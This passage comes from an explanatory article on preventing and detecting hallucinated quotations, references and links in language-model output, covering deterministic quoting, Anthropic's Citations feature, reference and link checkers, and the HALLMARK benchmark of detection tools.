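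CopyGen raised the average to 70.3%, but it doesn't guarantee exact copying, because the model returns to ordinary generation whenever the software rejects a proposal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exact copying is a problem of control during decoding, but their results suggest that training matters at least as much. Models trained on the task reached 91.3% without CopyGen and 95.2% with it.

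### Letting software insert the words

A model cannot miscopy a quotation if software inserts the text instead. *Deterministic Quoting*, by Yeung, describes a method of doing this for medical uses. Software divides the source documents into short passages and gives each a unique label. The model reads the labelled passages and includes a label wherever a quotation should appear. Software then discards any quoted words the model has generated, looks up the label, and inserts the original passage in a coloured box. If the label does not exist, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

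The guarantee covers only the text in the box. The model still writes the text around it and chooses which passage to show. On a private test set of 60, Yeung's team found no altered text in the boxes, as the design ensures, and judged 92% of the quoted passages relevant. The comparison system without the boxes scored 90%, so the method didn't noticeably change how relevant the passages were.

Anthropic (2025) sells a similar feature, called Citations, to developers who build on its Claude models. Its documentation, *Citations*, uses the example document "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Software splits the document into sentences. When Claude answers that the grass is green, it also outputs a pointer, which software converts into the document's number, the character positions 0 to 20 and the sentence found there. Anthropic guarantees that these pointers are valid, but not that every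 statement will have one. The feature cannot cite scanned documents without extractable text.

The extra cost is small because splitting the documents adds only slightly to the input, and developers do not pay for the quoted text as output. They still have to build the part that finds the relevant documents, as Willison points out. Anthropic quotes a customer, Endex, as saying that source hallucinations and formatting issues fell from 10% to 0%. Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how Endex measured this, though the design should reduce invented passages to zero.

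Real words can still mislead. Suppose an article on a dam contains these six sentences:

1. The minister defended the dam.
2. "Here is what my opponents will tell you.
3. The dam could collapse tomorrow.
4. That is nonsense."
5. The site engineer was less sure.
6. "It needs repairs before winter."

A model can attach a valid pointer to any of these sentences and still get the attribution wrong:

| The model's own words | Sentence inserted by software | What is wrong |
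|---|---|---|
| The minister said: | 6. "It needs repairs before winter." | The speaker: the engineer said it |
| The minister said: | 3. "The dam could collapse tomorrow." | The context: the minister was describing a claim in order to reject it |
| Tests have shown that the dam is safe: | 4. "That is nonsense." | The support: the article mentions no tests |

Developers could prevent many errors of the first kind. Anthropic's feature accepts text that the developer has already divided into passages, which the documentation recommends for transcripts. If each passage held one speaker's words with the speaker's name in front, software would insert the name along with the quotation. A reader would then see "Site engineer" beneath "The minister said" when the model had named the wrong speaker. News articles rarely come divided by speaker, so somebody would have to mark the speakers first.

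Choosing relevant passages is harder than copying them. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system that returns only passages copied from a collection of more than 100,000 papers on computational linguistics. Its title calls the system "hallucination-free". To test how well models select passages, the researchers marked the relevant words in 100 sections retrieved for 20 queries. About 65% of the words the best model selected were relevant, and it found 45% of all the relevant words. One query asked how many training examples remained in a dataset after some had been discarded. The retrieved section did not discuss this, but four of the tested models quoted other details from it anyway. The test was small, and relevance is partly a matter of opinion, but checking that such a passage was copied exactly would not show a reader that it answered a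 different question.

### Looking up a reference

Other tools check the model's answer without changing the model. To check a reference, the software searches databases for the title, compares the authors and date, and opens the link. It needs a rule for deciding whether a record it finds describes the same work.

One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two titles share by the number of different words across both. Not counting "to" and "and", GPT-4's invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* shares three of five words with the real *Introduction to Operations Research*, which gives a similarity of 0.6. Software with a threshold of 0.85 would reject the match, but a threshold of 0.3 would let it through, and the software might then "correct" the invented book into a real one unrelated to the claim. However, a high threshold also rejects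 real works whose subtitle the model has left out.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested how well a lookup can repair references. BibTeX is a format that stores the author, title, year and other details of a reference in separate fields. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked them to write the BibTeX entries using web search. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had every field right. Accuracy per field fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Only 1.8% of the fields were invented, while 10.1% were missing.

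The researchers then used a program called clibib to fetch each paper's record from a service that draws on publishers' databases. If the titles were at least 0.3 similar, the model revised its entry to agree with the record. This raised the share of correct fields to 91.5% and of correct entries to 78.3%, and made only 0.8% of the previously correct fields wrong. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, call clibib and produce the entry in a single step, that figure was 4.8%.

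The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. In the revision step, the software seems to have taken each paper's address or identifier from the benchmark's own records, whereas someone checking a chatbot's reference has only what the chatbot supplied. The researchers also built much of their answer key with clibib, which gave the revised entries an advantage. The scoring for authors was lenient too, because an entry counted as correct if the first author's surname matched. Requiring every surname to match lowered the accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%, although about a quarter of the affected entries differed only in how they formatted the names.

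### Checking links

A link is easier to test than a reference because software can try to open it. It is harder to tell whether a dead link ever worked. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't.

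Across ten models and research agents with web access, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links were hallucinated by this rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent, which gave about 113 links per report, had the highest rate. The archive had no record of any of the dead links from four OpenAI models, which suggests that the models generated the addresses themselves. The researchers consider their rates conservative, but a real page that the archive never saved also counts as hallucinated.

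They then gave three models a link checker, urlhealth, and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as "likely hallucinated", so its true failure rate may be higher than 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds.

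The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same rate applies here, another 1% to 2% of all the links were broken, which is more than the checker had confirmed as broken for most of the models.

A working link proves only that a page exists. A model told that its link is dead can substitute any live page on the same subject, and this experiment did not test whether the new pages supported the claims. The study also did not examine invented quotations credited to real pages.

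### When the checker is wrong

Many programs and chatbots are now offered as ways to detect invented references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared them on 2,526 references in BibTeX format. Of these, 1,036 were real references to papers, mostly from leading machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The rest contained errors of 14 types, such as a nonexistent conference or a real paper listed with another paper's authors. The researchers made most of the faulty references by altering real ones or having a model invent new ones, and took 108 from published papers.

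The researchers compared twelve language models working from memory, models with database searches, and a program that checks only whether a DOI works. They also tested their own program, bibtex-updater, alone and as the first stage of a two-stage check. In the second stage, a language model with search tools examines only the references for which the program's result is uncertain.

Kim and colleagues report what share of the false references each checker caught and what share of the real ones it wrongly flagged. Applied to 1,000 references of which 20 are false, the rates work out as follows:

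| Checker | False references caught, of 20 | Real references flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check only | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Two-stage check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

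Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases made it catch more false references but also wrongly flag more real ones. No database lists every paper, and the model tended to treat a reference as invented after one search found nothing. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details contradict a record, and sending the remaining doubtful cases to a person.

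Most of the models also wrongly flagged real papers more often when the papers were recent. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. For almost every model, the hardest errors to catch were titles that differed from a real one by a word or two and real papers credited to the wrong authors.

The two-stage check has the best result in the table, but the researchers developed it alongside the benchmark and describe its score as an upper bound. Even at that score, only about one in ten of the references it flagged on arXiv would be invented, because only about 0.4% of references there were invented in August 2025.

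False alarms matter because each one is a false accusation against a named author. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions, rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references, and reported a significant rate of false alarms. People also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Some checkers flag a real paper cited with the wrong conference, and others ignore it. When Kim and colleagues stopped counting such cases as hallucinations, their program alone performed better than the two-stage check.

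### Why quotes are harder to check

Spoken remarks have no catalogue like those for scholarly papers, and many have no transcript. Checking software may be unable to read a remark behind a newspaper's paywall or find an exact match for a translated quote.

Failing to find a quote is therefore weak evidence that it was fabricated. Suppose a checker searches the web for 100 quotes, of which 90 are real and 10 are fabricated, and finds 70% of the real ones. It will miss 27 real quotes along with the 10 fabricated ones, so 73% of the quotes it cannot find are real. Software should label these quotes "not found" rather than delete them, and leave the decision to a person. Asking the supposed speaker is slow and, as in the *Guardian* case, doesn't always settle the matter.

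A similarity threshold that works well for titles could approve a quote with the opposite meaning. "The deal is fair" and "The deal is not fair" share four of five words, a similarity of 0.8. For quotes, software should ignore only differences such as capital letters and the shape of quotation marks, and show a person any other mismatch.

Checking a quote is much easier when the answer names a page and the software can read all of it. If the exact quoted words are not on that page, the citation is wrong, even if the person said them somewhere else. Agrawal et al. and Naser filtered references by looking for agreement between repeated answers or between models, which is a weaker substitute.

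The table compares the methods by the errors they address and by their costs.

| | Constrained decoding | Copying by pointer | Looking up references and links | Searching the cited page for the quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented work or link** | Prevents it if titles and addresses must also come from the index | Prevents it in the citations that software inserts | Catches many | Raises a flag when the page will not open |
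| **Fabricated or altered quote** | Prevents it inside the constrained passage | Prevents it inside the inserted passage | Misses it | Catches it |
| **Wrong speaker or author** | Misses it | Exposes it if each passage carries its speaker's name | Can catch wrong authors of works, but not wrong speakers | Misses it |
| **Real words out of context** | Misses it | Misses it unless the passage is long enough | Misses it | Misses it |
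| **Source does not support the claim** | Misses it | Misses it, but shows the reader the passage | Misses it | Misses it |
| **Cost** | An index, and access to the model's probabilities | Dividing up documents, and slightly more input | Database searches, and people to review flags | A quick text search, and people to review mismatches |
| **False alarms** | None, but it can force a real quote that does not fit | None | From 4% to 70% of real references in HALLMARK's main test | Translations, and text hidden from the software |
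| **Coverage** | Texts in the index | Supplied documents with readable text | Works in databases and links that software can test | Pages that software can read in full |

A model can also make a false attribution without quotation marks. If it writes that Graham called the pay cuts illegal, constrained decoding never switches on, and there is no passage for software to insert or exact wording to search for. Someone has to read what she said and decide whether the sentence is a fair account of it.
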